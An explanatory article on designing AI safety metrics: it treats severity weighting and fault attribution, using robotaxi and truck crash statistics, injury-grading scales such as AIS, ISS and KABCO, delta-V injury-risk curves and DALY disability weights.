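# Choosing harm metrics and fault attribution when measuring AI system safety

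## What a safety metric counts, and the two choices inside it

A safety metric for an AI system measures how much harm occurs relative to how much the system is used. Regulators, companies, insurers and researchers use these metrics to track a system over time, or to compare it with another system or with the people who did the same work before. The best-developed examples come from robotaxis (driverless taxis), because US rules require their operators to report crashes and there are long records of how often human drivers crash. Similar metrics are appearing for chatbots, medical software and other AI systems, usually based on more limited data.

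Every safety metric involves choices about how to weigh severity and how much of a harm to attribute to the system, even if it seems to involve neither. Two analysts who agree on every event in the record can therefore disagree about which system is safer. They might disagree about whether a broken leg should count the same as a scratched bumper or a hundred times as much, or about whether to include a crash that a drunk driver started but the software had time to avoid.

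### One formula

The usual form in road safety is a rate. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, a set of recommendations for studies of automated vehicles already on the road, describe it as crashes of some severity over a measure of exposure such as miles travelled, which the analyst then compares with a benchmark. Written so that both choices are visible, the metric is

$$M=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i\in I} w_i\,a_i$$

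Here *I* is the set of incidents counted, where an incident is an event that involved the AI system and harmed someone or something. The severity weight *w* scales each incident by how bad the harm was, whoever caused it. The attribution factor *a* is the share of that harm, from 0 to 1, that the metric attributes to the system. *E* is exposure, the amount of use over which the incidents accumulated. The result means little alone, so analysts compare it with a benchmark rate, which is the same quantity for human drivers, a rival product, or whatever else would do the work.

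Setting every *w* and every *a* to 1 gives a plain count of incidents per unit of use. Most published rates are slightly more selective. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, counts crashes regardless of fault, so *a* is always 1, but it sets *w* by severity. One of its rates gives a weight of 1 to any crash that injured someone and 0 to the rest. By that measure, its cars had 0.67 crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, against 3.77 for the human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. When only crashes causing serious injury or death get a weight of 1, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21, a reduction of 95%. Both comparisons cover the same fleet and miles, but they differ in their weights and in how Waymo adjusts the benchmark. It raises the human rate for all injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police,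 but does not adjust the rate for serious ones.

An at-fault rate changes the other factor, *a*, keeping it at 1 where the system was at fault and setting it to 0 everywhere else. This rule is known as a fault filter. Values in between are also possible. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, so a robotaxi in a three-vehicle crash with one death is assigned a third of a death regardless of fault. The shares of all the vehicles add up to one, so no death is counted twice or left out when several fleets combine their totals.

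The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses in the United States, uses a version in which both factors are explicit. Under FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), a crash that left a vehicle needing a tow but hurt nobody weighs 1, and a crash with an injury or a death weighs 2, with 1 more if hazardous material escaped. The agency multiplies that weight by 3 for crashes in the last six months, by 2 for those between six and twelve months old, and by 1 for those up to two years old. It excludes crashes that its reviewers have judged "not preventable". It then divides the company's total by fleet size, adjusted for mileage, and ranks the company against others with similar vehicles and numbers of crashes.

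Suppose a company with ten trucks and a mileage adjustment of 1 has had three crashes: one with an injury two months ago (2 × 3 = 6), a tow-away fourteen months ago (1 × 1 = 1), and a fatal one nine months ago (2 × 2 = 4). The total is 11, or 1.1 per truck. If the reviewers find that the fatal crash was not preventable, the total falls to 7 and the measure to 0.7, even though the company's driving has not changed. The severity weights matter just as much, since a death counts no more in this measure than a broken arm that needed hospital treatment.

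| Metric | Severity weight *w* | Attribution factor *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count per mile | 1 for every incident | 1 |
| Waymo's "serious injury or worse" rate | 1 for a serious injury or death, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| At-fault injury rate | 1 for any injury, otherwise 0 | 1 if the system was at fault, otherwise 0 |
| Koopman's fatalities per mile | Number of deaths | 1 divided by the number of vehicles in the crash |
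| FMCSA's crash measure | 1 or 2, plus 1 for a hazardous release, multiplied for recency | 0 if "not preventable", otherwise 1 |

### Incidents, exposure and the benchmark

Anyone building a safety metric has to decide which events to count before deciding how to weight them. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required operators of automated vehicles to report crashes under a Standing General Order, at a threshold far below the one at which police normally write a report. Records of human crashes come mostly from the police, so a direct comparison would set minor automated-vehicle crashes against more serious human ones. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, started with 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 243 that involved an evident injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. But operators often tow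 a robotaxi with only light damage because it can no longer drive itself. Counting a tow only when it was the other party's vehicle reduced the total to 119.

The definition of involvement also excludes some crashes. To match police records, Waymo compares only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, and leaves out vehicles parked in a valid space. If a robotaxi stopped abruptly and caused two cars behind it to hit each other but not the robotaxi, the comparison would exclude that crash, although the federal order may still require a report.

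Recorded injuries also depend on who was present. More than half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an automated vehicle with nobody aboard. Someone was hurt in 28% of the automated-vehicle crashes he compared and in 66% of the human ones. The first figure rises to 44% for vehicles with people inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This correction is approximate because occupied trips may differ in route and time of day. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes are down by 82% too. Scanlon and colleagues discuss weighting a crash by the probability of injury that its physics implies, rather than by the injury that occurred. This reduces the effect of luck on the weight but makes it more dependent on a model.

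Outside driving, even counting incidents is unreliable. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database of AI incidents for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, with one harm each. For 2025 they found twelve, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms in total, because some entries described groups of users rather than single cases. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold.

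Neither rise would show that chatbots had become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the system, and how often each use ends in harm. Measuring exposure, which they define as the opportunity for harm to occur, separates the last two. For a car, the unit of exposure might be a mile. For their chatbot question, it is a conversation in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Dividing by all conversations would give a very different rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the denominator defines the question. Where no denominator exists, as with most robotaxi operators, Jang compares the mix of crash types instead. This can show that automated vehicles have proportionally fewer single-vehicle crashes,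 but not whether they crash more or less often.

A fleet's crash rate and the human rate it is compared with must use the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. As Waymo explains on its data page, that is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts how often its own vehicles crash, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make an average fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

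Place matters even more than units. The human benchmark for injury crashes in Waymo's data is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a robotaxi with a rate of 3 would be below the benchmark in San Francisco and above it in Phoenix. Waymo's benchmark covers all human drivers in the counties where it operates, including drunk and distracted ones, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody has a good figure for how many miles they drive.

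Any benchmark needs to weight harms and attribute fault by the same rules used for the AI system. If an operator left out crashes that other people caused, but the human benchmark still included them, part of any measured improvement would come from the difference in counting.

### Involvement, cause, avoidability and fault

The attribution factor is hard to set because people treat four questions as one: whether the system was involved, whether it caused the harm, whether it could have avoided the harm, and whether it was legally at fault. The answers can differ for the same crash.

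The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* describes a crash in San Francisco on the night of 3 November 2023. The fleeing car hit a driverless Waymo and a car beside it, both of which had entered the intersection on green, and then struck pedestrians on the sidewalk. Nobody in the Waymo was hurt, but one pedestrian had major injuries. In a hypothetical variant of this crash, the AI-driven car detects the fleeing car early enough to brake and stay clear, but does not brake.

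The robotaxi was clearly involved. Waymo's method classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole crash sequence, so the pedestrian's injury would make this a serious-injury crash for the robotaxi once a police report confirmed how severe the injury was.

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, and the collision had several. It would not have happened if the fleeing driver had stopped at the light or, in the imagined version, if the AI-driven car had braked. A system can be a cause of a collision but not of every injury that follows. The pedestrian's injury has to be considered separately, because the fleeing car might have left the road even without hitting anything.

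Avoidable harm is harm that a stated reference agent would have prevented or lessened in the same situation. In the imagined crash, a driver who checks the cross street before entering on green would have stopped in time, but one who trusts the light might not have, so whether the harm was avoidable depends on the chosen reference. FMCSA's reference is a driver of "normal judgment and foresight". Under its standard, as reproduced in Transport Topics' *FMCSA Adds Four Crash Types to Non-Preventable List*, a crash is preventable if such a driver could have foreseen it and avoided it without risking another mishap.

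Fault is a legal finding that a party breached a duty of care and is responsible for the harm. The driver who ran the light would bear most or all of the fault here, though US states divide fault differently. The US truck regulator, FMCSA, separates fault from whether a crash was avoidable. *Crash Preventability Determination Program* (2020) states that the program's findings do not establish liability, fault or negligence, and federal law bars their use in civil suits for damages. Waymo publishes no fault figures because, it says, fault is a legal determination.

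In the formula, involvement determines whether the crash is counted at all, and the other questions give competing rules for setting *a*. A metric based on involvement counts the imagined crash fully against the AI-driven car, as does one based on avoidability if the reference driver is attentive. A fault filter would probably not count it at all. If a pedestrian had died, Koopman's equal split among the three vehicles would count a third of the crash against the AI-driven car. These differences do not average out when serious incidents are rare. Waymo's published figures imply only about three serious-injury crashes in its whole record, so including or excluding one would change the rate by about a third.

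A metric that takes fault into account also needs a rule for crashes where fault can't be determined. FMCSA excludes a crash only if the company submits evidence and reviewers find that the crash was not preventable. If the reviewers can't decide, the crash still counts at full weight. Excluding undecided crashes would produce lower numbers from the same evidence.

### What the number is for

Which answer matters depends partly on how the metric will be used. Compensation depends on who was at fault and how large the loss was. An engineer improving a design will find avoidable crashes more useful, including those somebody else started, because they show where different behaviour would have helped. Deaths or injuries per mile can inform the public about the total harm on the roads without any finding of blame.

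A record of past crashes can inform a deployment decision but not settle it, because the decision depends on how safe the system will be in the future. Waymo uses its crash comparison to estimate the effect of its cars against the status quo, but it judges whether a new software release is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence assembled before release. Lin and colleagues warn more generally against taking data gathered for one purpose as evidence for another. For example, California's reports on how often test vehicles disengaged from automated driving were records of each company's testing, but readers could easily mistake them for a ranking.

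A safety metric can also be used for prediction, and there is direct evidence on whether attribution improves it. FMCSA's *Crash Weighting Analysis* (2015) tested whether the agency's crash measure would identify dangerous companies better if it took account of the truck's role. Reviewers read 10,892 police reports, nearly all of fatal crashes, and looked for the party whose action or failure had made each crash inevitable. They assigned that role to the truck or bus, or its driver, in about 36% of cases, and to neither in 61%. Yet when the agency weighted crashes by role, or removed those not attributed to the company, the companies it flagged had later crash rates between 1.3% lower and 0.7% higher than those flagged by the original measure. With fatal crashes alone, removal improved prediction by 1.8% to 5.0%, but fatal crashes made up only about 3% of the total. Role was known for fewer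 than a fifth of the crashes in the full test, so the test could have understated an effect.

Five years later the agency began removing crashes it found were not preventable. Its notice cited companies' concern that listing all crashes without indicating which were preventable could give a wrong impression of the risk the companies posed. That concern is about fairness and public information, and the weak result on prediction has no bearing on it.

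## Scales that grade how badly a person was hurt

Applying a severity weight requires a grade of injury. For road crashes, the grade usually comes from hospital coders, who work from medical records, often days or weeks after the crash, or from police officers, who grade people at the roadside. Hospital grades are more reliable, but police grades exist for far more crashes, so comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers mostly rely on police grades. An analyst who has neither can use evidence about the crash itself, such as whether an airbag deployed or how sharply a vehicle changed speed.

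### Grading a single injury

The standard hospital scale is the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) first published in 1969. It lists injuries by type, location and severity, with grades of 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) and 6 (maximal, meaning untreatable). Grade 6 applies only to particular injuries and is not a code for death, as AAAM's *General AIS FAQs* explain, so an injury graded 4 stays a 4 even if the patient dies of it. Code 9 marks injuries recorded in too little detail to grade, and an analyst has to remove these before finding a patient's highest grade.

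Hospital staff assign the grades using a detailed key. In New South Wales, for example, accredited staff at each hospital's trauma registry do this (NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation, *Injury scoring*). The people who assign grades do not need clinical training, according to Sochor's *Introduction of MAIS3 Plus* (2022), because the scale describes damage to anatomy, such as a torn liver or a broken femur, rather than the body's response. Blood pressure, for example, depends on how quickly help came, the patient's age and whether they had been drinking, but a fracture is the same whenever someone records it. The drawback is that a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old with the same broken femur get the same grade, although the older patient is in more danger.

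Many hospital records contain only billing codes, which software can convert to AIS grades, though imperfectly. Mark Zonfrillo of Brown University tested one conversion table against expert reviews of patients' charts, and the highest grade in each body region matched 44% to 86% of the time.

AIS grades are ranks, so a grade 4 injury is worse than a grade 2 injury but not twice as bad. Each grade also combines several considerations. *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks* lists them as the energy of the impact, the extent of organ damage, the threat to life, permanent impairment and the length of treatment.

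A person's maximum AIS, or MAIS, is their highest AIS grade. According to AAAM's *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)*, the European Commission and a group of national road-safety officials agreed in January 2013 to define a serious road injury as MAIS 3 or higher. Researchers commonly use the same threshold to check the injury grades that police assign.

### Combining several injuries

MAIS ignores everything except the worst injury. The Injury Severity Score (ISS), which Baker and colleagues proposed in 1974, takes account of up to three:

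$$\text{ISS}=A^2+B^2+C^2$$

*A*, *B* and *C* are the highest AIS grades in the three worst-injured of six body regions: head and neck, face, chest, abdomen, limbs, and external (mainly skin). If any injury is a grade 6, the score is automatically 75, the same as for three grade 5 injuries.

*A Comprehensive Model for Trauma Research Design* works through a patient with five injuries:

| Injury | Region | AIS grade |
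|---|---|---|
| Major liver laceration | Abdomen | 4 |
| Major kidney laceration | Abdomen | 4 |
| Bleeding around the brain | Head and neck | 3 |
| Deep cut to the tongue | Face | 2 |
| Multiple abrasions | External | 1 |

This patient's MAIS is 4. The ISS adds the squares of the highest injury scores from the three worst-injured regions, so it is 4² + 3² + 2² = 29. The torn kidney adds nothing because the liver injury already counts for the abdomen.

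The squares have an empirical justification. *The injury severity score*, a later analysis of the 1974 data on 2,128 patients, compared death rates across combinations of grades. The correlation with the death rate was 0.77 for the sum of the three grades and 0.92 for the sum of their squares. It was also 0.92 for the sum of their cubes, so these data don't show that squaring is better than cubing.

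The formula leaves gaps in the scale. No three grades can produce a score of 7 or 15, so AAAM's cut-off for serious injury, a score above 15, starts at 16. No score falls between 66 and 75 either. More seriously, patients with different injuries can have the same score. A single critical injury (5,0,0) scores 25, and so does a severe injury plus a serious one (4,3,0).

*Differences in mortality predictions between injury severity score triplets* (Russell, Halcomb and colleagues, 2004) checked whether patients with the same injury severity score (ISS) but different combinations of injury grades were equally likely to die. At one trauma service, among patients with a score of 25, 20.6% of those with (5,0,0) died and none of those with (4,3,0) did. At a score of 41, the death rates were 60% for (5,4,0) and 11.1% for (4,4,3). The pair at 33 went the other way, with half of the (4,4,1) patients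 dying but only 6.7% of the (5,2,2) patients. *Different AIS triplets* (Aharonson-Daniel, Giveon and colleagues, 2006), a larger study of 35,827 patients at ten hospitals, supports the main pattern. It found that among patients with equal scores, the odds of dying were 2.3 to 7.4 times higher for the combination with the higher top grade. An analyst who used ISS as a severity weight would therefore treat quite different harms as equal.

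The New Injury Severity Score (NISS), from 1997, adds the squares of the three highest grades regardless of body region. The patient in the table then scores 4² + 4² + 3² = 41, which now counts the kidney injury. Aharonson-Daniel and colleagues found that NISS still has the problem of equal scores.

Researchers usually test these scores by how well they separate patients who die from patients who survive. They usually measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation. *Comparison of the Ability to Predict Mortality* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2016) pooled 11 studies and found an AUC of 0.90 for ISS and 0.91 for NISS, although only five of the studies tested NISS.

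Both scores predict death less well when every patient is badly hurt. Säkkinen, Partio and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive performance of ISS and NISS for clinical outcomes*, studied 1,112 patients at a Finnish hospital, all with a NISS of at least 16. The AUC for death was 0.752 for ISS and 0.777 for NISS, a difference that chance could explain, even though NISS gave a higher score to 76% of the patients. *The counterintuitive effect of multiple injuries in severity scoring* cites studies in which the single highest AIS grade predicted death better than either score, which is some evidence that counting the extra injuries adds little. That makes a simple MAIS threshold easier to defend, at least where death is the concern.

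### What police officers record

US police use the KABCO scale, which the National Safety Council developed in 1966. K means killed; A, B and C are injuries in descending order of severity; and O means no apparent injury. Each person gets one letter, which doesn't indicate the type of injury. The scale's main advantage, according to a National Academies Press report, is that virtually every state has it in its police crash database.

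For decades most states defined A as an "incapacitating" or "disabling" injury. Federal rules then required them to adopt a new definition, "suspected serious injury", by April 2019. The new definition covers deep cuts that expose tissue or bleed heavily, broken or distorted limbs, crush injuries, suspected skull, chest or abdominal injuries beyond bruises and minor cuts, major burns, paralysis, and unconsciousness when leaving the scene. A broken arm meets this definition whatever grade the hospital gives it. Police and hospital grades would therefore sometimes disagree even if officers made no mistakes, because the two systems define "serious" differently.

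*Assessing the Accuracy of "Serious Injury" Reporting* (Burdett, Li and colleagues, 2020) linked Wisconsin police reports to hospital records and found large disagreement over who was seriously injured, counting MAIS 3 or higher as serious. In 2017, the first year of the new definition there, 62.5% of the 2,610 people whom police had graded A had only a minor or moderate injury. Of those graded B, C or O, 2.5% were seriously injured. Because far more people get those grades, the paper's counts imply that police had graded about 31% of the seriously injured survivors below A.

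Earlier research had found that officers overestimate severity more when there is a lot of blood. Burdett and colleagues reported that people graded A in 2017 who had facial injuries averaged only 1.57 on the hospital scale for the face, compared with 2.55 for the chest, where damage is harder to see. The new definition made little difference to overestimation, which had averaged 63.7% from 2009 to 2016. Another Wisconsin study, *Evaluation of Law Enforcement Agency Injury Severity Assessments*, found no significant effect of the change, immediately or over time.

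National data give a similar picture. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes tables for converting police grades into hospital ones, most recently in Wang (2023), in *KABCO-to-MAIS Translators*. They estimate how people with each police grade divide among the hospital grades:

| Police grade | No injury | MAIS 1 | MAIS 2 | MAIS 3 or worse, including deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 31% | 30% | 33% |
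| B | 13% | 69% | 14% | 5% |
| C | 39% | 53% | 6% | 2% |
| O | 93% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

In the tow-away crashes from 2017 to 2019 that Wang used, just under half of the vehicle occupants who survived a MAIS 3 or worse injury had a police grade of A. Most of the rest had a B or a C.

These conversions are not very stable. In NHTSA's previous tables, about 21% of A grades corresponded to MAIS 3 or worse, compared with 33% in the current ones. The newer tables use more recent crashes and a later version of AIS, and both can change the figure. The meaning of an A also depends on who was hurt. Outside the tow-away sample, about 51% of A grades for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists correspond to MAIS 3 or worse, compared with about 10% of those for belted occupants. Those two figures depend partly on crash data from the 1980s, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

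Errors in police grades matter less for a safety comparison if officers overstate injuries by the same proportion in robotaxi crashes and human ones, because the ratio between the two rates stays the same. But a fleet whose A grades mostly went to belted passengers could have the same rate of A grades as human drivers and a much lower rate of MAIS 3 injuries.

### Judging severity from the crash itself

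Airbag deployment is the simplest substitute for an injury grade because it is a yes-or-no fact, and both police records and federal robotaxi reports include it. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe it as a commonly reported field in police data, which makes it easy to match across sources. It is a weak guide to harm outside the car, though, because a vehicle can badly injure a pedestrian without deploying an airbag.

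In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used airbag deployment as part of a broader judgement. They read the narratives of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They treated a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, since that implied a faster impact and an expensive repair. They gave little weight to a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. They judged 22% of the crashes reportable or possibly reportable. The share was 14% when the automated vehicle was stationary and 55% when it was travelling at 45 mph or more. This method separates trivial crashes from ordinary ones, but it doesn't measure how badly anyone was hurt.

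A more physical measure is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision. It differs from travel speed because it depends on what the vehicle hits. If two vehicles collide in a straight line and do not bounce apart, the first one's delta-V is

$$\Delta v_1=\frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\times v_{\text{closing}}$$

where the *m*s are the two masses and the closing speed is how fast the vehicles approach each other. A car that hits a stationary car of equal mass at 30 mph has a delta-V of 15 mph, and so does the car it hits. If the moving vehicle is twice as heavy, its own delta-V falls to 10 mph and the lighter car's rises to 20 mph.

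Waymo estimates delta-V with a model of this kind, using measurements from its vehicles' sensors, and takes the higher value of the vehicles involved. Up to June 2026, delta-V was below 1 mph in 41% of the crashes it had reported to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and the share ranged from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco. Collisions this gentle usually leave dents and scratches, so a plain count of reported crashes includes many events with almost no potential for injury. Waymo says nobody can yet estimate the equivalent share for human drivers with much certainty. Waymo's share may also change for reasons unrelated to driving, because in June 2025 NHTSA raised its reporting threshold closer to the one for police reports.

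An injury risk function goes a step further and converts delta-V into a probability of injury. Researchers build one from past crashes for which they know both the physics and the hospital grades, often by fitting a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{MAIS 3 or higher})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1\Delta v)}}$$

The data determine *b*₀ and *b*₁. Extra terms or separate curves can account for the direction of impact, seat-belt use and age. Side impacts need to be handled separately because there is less car between the occupant and the other vehicle. For pedestrians, researchers normally use the vehicle's speed at impact.

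Suppose *b*₀ is −6 and *b*₁ is 0.15 per mph, values invented for illustration. The probability of a serious injury is then 1.1% at a delta-V of 10 mph and 18% at 30 mph. Ten crashes at the lower delta-V add up to 0.11 expected serious injuries, less than the 0.18 from one crash at the higher delta-V. An analyst can use these probabilities as the physics-based severity weights that the RAVE Checklist discusses.

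Estimating injury risk from a curve helps when serious injuries are too rare to compare directly, and it lets researchers score an empty robotaxi as if someone had been inside. But a curve based on older cars will overstate the danger to people in newer cars with better protection.

### Waymo's outcome levels

Waymo's comparison with human drivers combines police grades, airbags and the company's own federal reports. It uses four main outcomes:

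| Outcome | A Waymo crash counts if | A human crash counts if |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | The federal report alleges an injury of any severity to anyone | Police recorded an injury to anyone |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | An airbag deployed in any vehicle involved | The same, in police records |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo vehicle | An airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | An airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted |
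| Serious injury or worse | The federal report alleges a serious injury or death, and police graded someone A or K | Police graded someone A or K |

The last outcome applies a stricter test to Waymo than to human drivers. Waymo requests a police report only if its federal report gave the worst alleged injury as serious or fatal. If an officer wrote A for an injury that Waymo had reported as moderate, the crash would count for a human driver but not for Waymo. The Wisconsin results suggest that officers often write A for moderate injuries, so this could lower Waymo's rate. Measuring the effect would require the police reports for Waymo's "moderate" crashes. IIHS researchers want robotaxi reports to use established injury scales, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*.

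Waymo grades each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so that its figures reflect harm to other people as well as its own passengers. This practice is common in road-safety research, and police reports often include a field for the worst injury.

Waymo also explains why it reports "serious injury or worse" rather than serious injuries alone. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes with a serious injury and one with a death over some distance, and a new system has two and nine. Counting only the serious injuries would show an 80% improvement. Including deaths makes the totals equal at eleven, but only a separate count of fatal crashes would show the eight additional ones. Waymo does not yet publish that count because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give the 2024 US average as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that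 rate the 271.3 million miles in Waymo's record would correspond to only about three deaths.

### Disability, psychological harm and the number of people hurt

All these grades are weighted towards threat to life, which is a poor guide to how long an injury lasts. The New Zealand Automobile Association's *Serious Injuries Final Report* (2017) points out that injuries posing no significant threat to life can still cause long-term disability. AIS takes some account of impairment, but a grade of 3 does not show whether the injury was a danger that has passed or a permanent loss. The combined scores are also weak predictors of recovery. Among the survivors in Säkkinen and colleagues' study, the AUC for predicting a long hospital stay was about 0.65 for ISS and 0.66 for NISS.

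These scales almost entirely omit psychological harm. AIS grades damage to anatomy, so someone who is physically unhurt in a crash but afterwards too frightened to travel has no injury to code. The police definition of a serious injury is also a list of physical signs. This omission may be tolerable for comparing cars, but it makes the scales unsuitable for most harms from chatbots, because a user can become suicidal without any physical injury.

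Grading each crash only by its worst injury ignores how many people were hurt, so a crash that breaks one person's leg counts the same as one that breaks four people's. Waymo accepts that injured people per mile is useful for measuring the total burden of crashes, but argues that it distorts comparisons between fleets. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, injuring two people. Their rate is two injuries in 200 miles. If a robotaxi travels 100 miles and has the same crash with a human driver, its operator records two injuries in 100 miles, which is twice the rate. As robotaxis become more common and start hitting each other, their rate would fall even if they crashed just as often.

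Dividing the number of injured people by the number of vehicles in the crash, much as Koopman does with deaths, removes this distortion. Waymo objects that this gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. Outside researchers also cannot calculate either version of the measure from NHTSA's robotaxi data, which include only the worst injury in each crash.

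## Turning grades of injury into one total

Injury grades rank harms by severity, but they don't specify how many broken wrists are as bad as one death. To add harms together, an analyst needs severity weights that do. Health researchers usually express these weights in years of healthy life, and transport economists in money. The two methods agree to within a factor of three for some lifelong injuries, but they can differ by a factor of several hundred for injuries that heal.

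### Years of healthy life

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to time in poor health. The World Bank introduced the measure in 1993 to compare the damage that different diseases and injuries do. Its main user today is the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) project, led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, describe it as the sum of years of life lost and years lived with disability. For a set of incidents, that is

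$$\text{DALYs}=(N\times L)+(C\times D\times T)$$

In the first bracket, which covers deaths, *N* is the number of people who died at a given age and *L* is the remaining life expectancy at that age. In the second, which covers injuries, *C* is the number of people injured, *T* is how many years the injury lasts, and *D* is its disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death.

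The GBD project now prefers to count disability by multiplying the weight by the number of people living with a condition in a given year. The version above suits a safety metric better because it assigns the whole future loss to the incident that caused it.

Remaining life expectancy comes from a reference table. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table* reports that the project builds the table from the lowest death rate observed at each age in any location with more than five million people. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* reports that a death at 20 then counts as about 69 years of life lost and a death at 80 as about 13.

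Suppose a crash kills one 20-year-old and leaves another with moderate lasting effects from a brain injury, which has a disability weight of 0.231. The death adds 69 DALYs, one for each remaining year of life expectancy. If the survivor lives for all 69 years, the injury adds 0.231 × 69 = 15.9 DALYs, for a total of 84.9. One death equals 4.3 of these injuries. The ratio would be the same for two 80-year-olds, because life expectancy cancels out. A lifelong injury counts as a fraction of a death at the same age, equal to its disability weight.

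Injuries that heal add far fewer DALYs. A broken forearm has a weight of 0.028, so one that heals in three months adds 0.028 × 0.25 = 0.007 DALYs. About 9,900 such fractures add as many DALYs as the death of one 20-year-old.

These weights come from Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, which covers 235 states of health. Those most relevant to crashes include:

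| Injury | Disability weight | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open wound, short term | 0.006 | 0.002–0.012 |
| Broken forearm, short term | 0.028 | 0.016–0.046 |
| Loss of one leg, lasting, treated | 0.039 | 0.023–0.059 |
| Broken kneecap, lower leg or ankle, short term | 0.050 | 0.032–0.075 |
| Concussion | 0.110 | 0.074–0.158 |
| Broken femur (not at the hip), short term | 0.111 | 0.074–0.156 |
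| Brain injury, moderate lasting effects | 0.231 | 0.156–0.324 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.296 | 0.198–0.414 |
| Brain injury, severe lasting effects | 0.637 | 0.462–0.789 |

Unlike the injury scales, DALYs also cover mental illness. A moderate episode of depression has a weight of 0.396, higher than that of a treated spinal cord injury below the neck. Six months of it amounts to 0.198 DALYs, as much as 28 broken forearms. An analyst could therefore measure harm from a chatbot and harm from a car on one scale, provided someone had diagnosed the illness and established how long it lasted.

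### How surveys set the weights

Salomon and colleagues combined surveys of about 61,000 people. Respondents read descriptions of two hypothetical people and said which was healthier. The descriptions used everyday language and were at most 35 words long, according to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which used the same weights for GBD 2021.

The researchers then converted these choices into distances with a probit model, which has the form

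$$P(\text{A judged healthier than B})=\Phi(s_B-s_A)$$

Here *s* is a condition's severity score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 69% of people say that A is healthier, B's severity score is 0.5 higher than A's. If 98% say so, the difference is about 2. The reasoning is that people disagree most about conditions that are nearly equally bad.

This shows how far apart the conditions are, but not how severe any of them is compared with death. To find that out, the researchers asked some respondents a "population health equivalence" question, which compares a programme that saves lives with one that prevents a non-fatal condition. Someone who thinks preventing 5,000 lifelong cases does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths gives the condition a weight of 0.2. The researchers used these answers to rescale the severity scores to run from 0 to 1.

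The rescaling is the weakest step, because the evidence for weighing injury against death is much weaker than the evidence for ranking injuries. The GBD 2010 study asked the equivalence question only in an open web survey, which recruited partly through journals and the investigators' professional networks, and 93% of respondents had higher education. The later European surveys asked it again, but a separate analysis suggested that the answers were not valid, so Salomon and colleagues went back to the 2010 data. Dutch researchers faced the same problem in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* and anchored their results to the GBD weights instead.

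The wording of an injury's description also affects its weight. The 2010 description of a spinal cord injury did not mention incontinence. After the researchers added it, the weight for a treated injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296, so one death equals 3.4 such injuries instead of 21.

It is less clear whether the weights hold across countries. *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, the GBD study for 2015, reported that they did not vary systematically between populations or by education or income. But a later survey of 37,318 people in Japan, *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries*, found that 24% of comparable weights differed from the GBD's by more than a factor of two.

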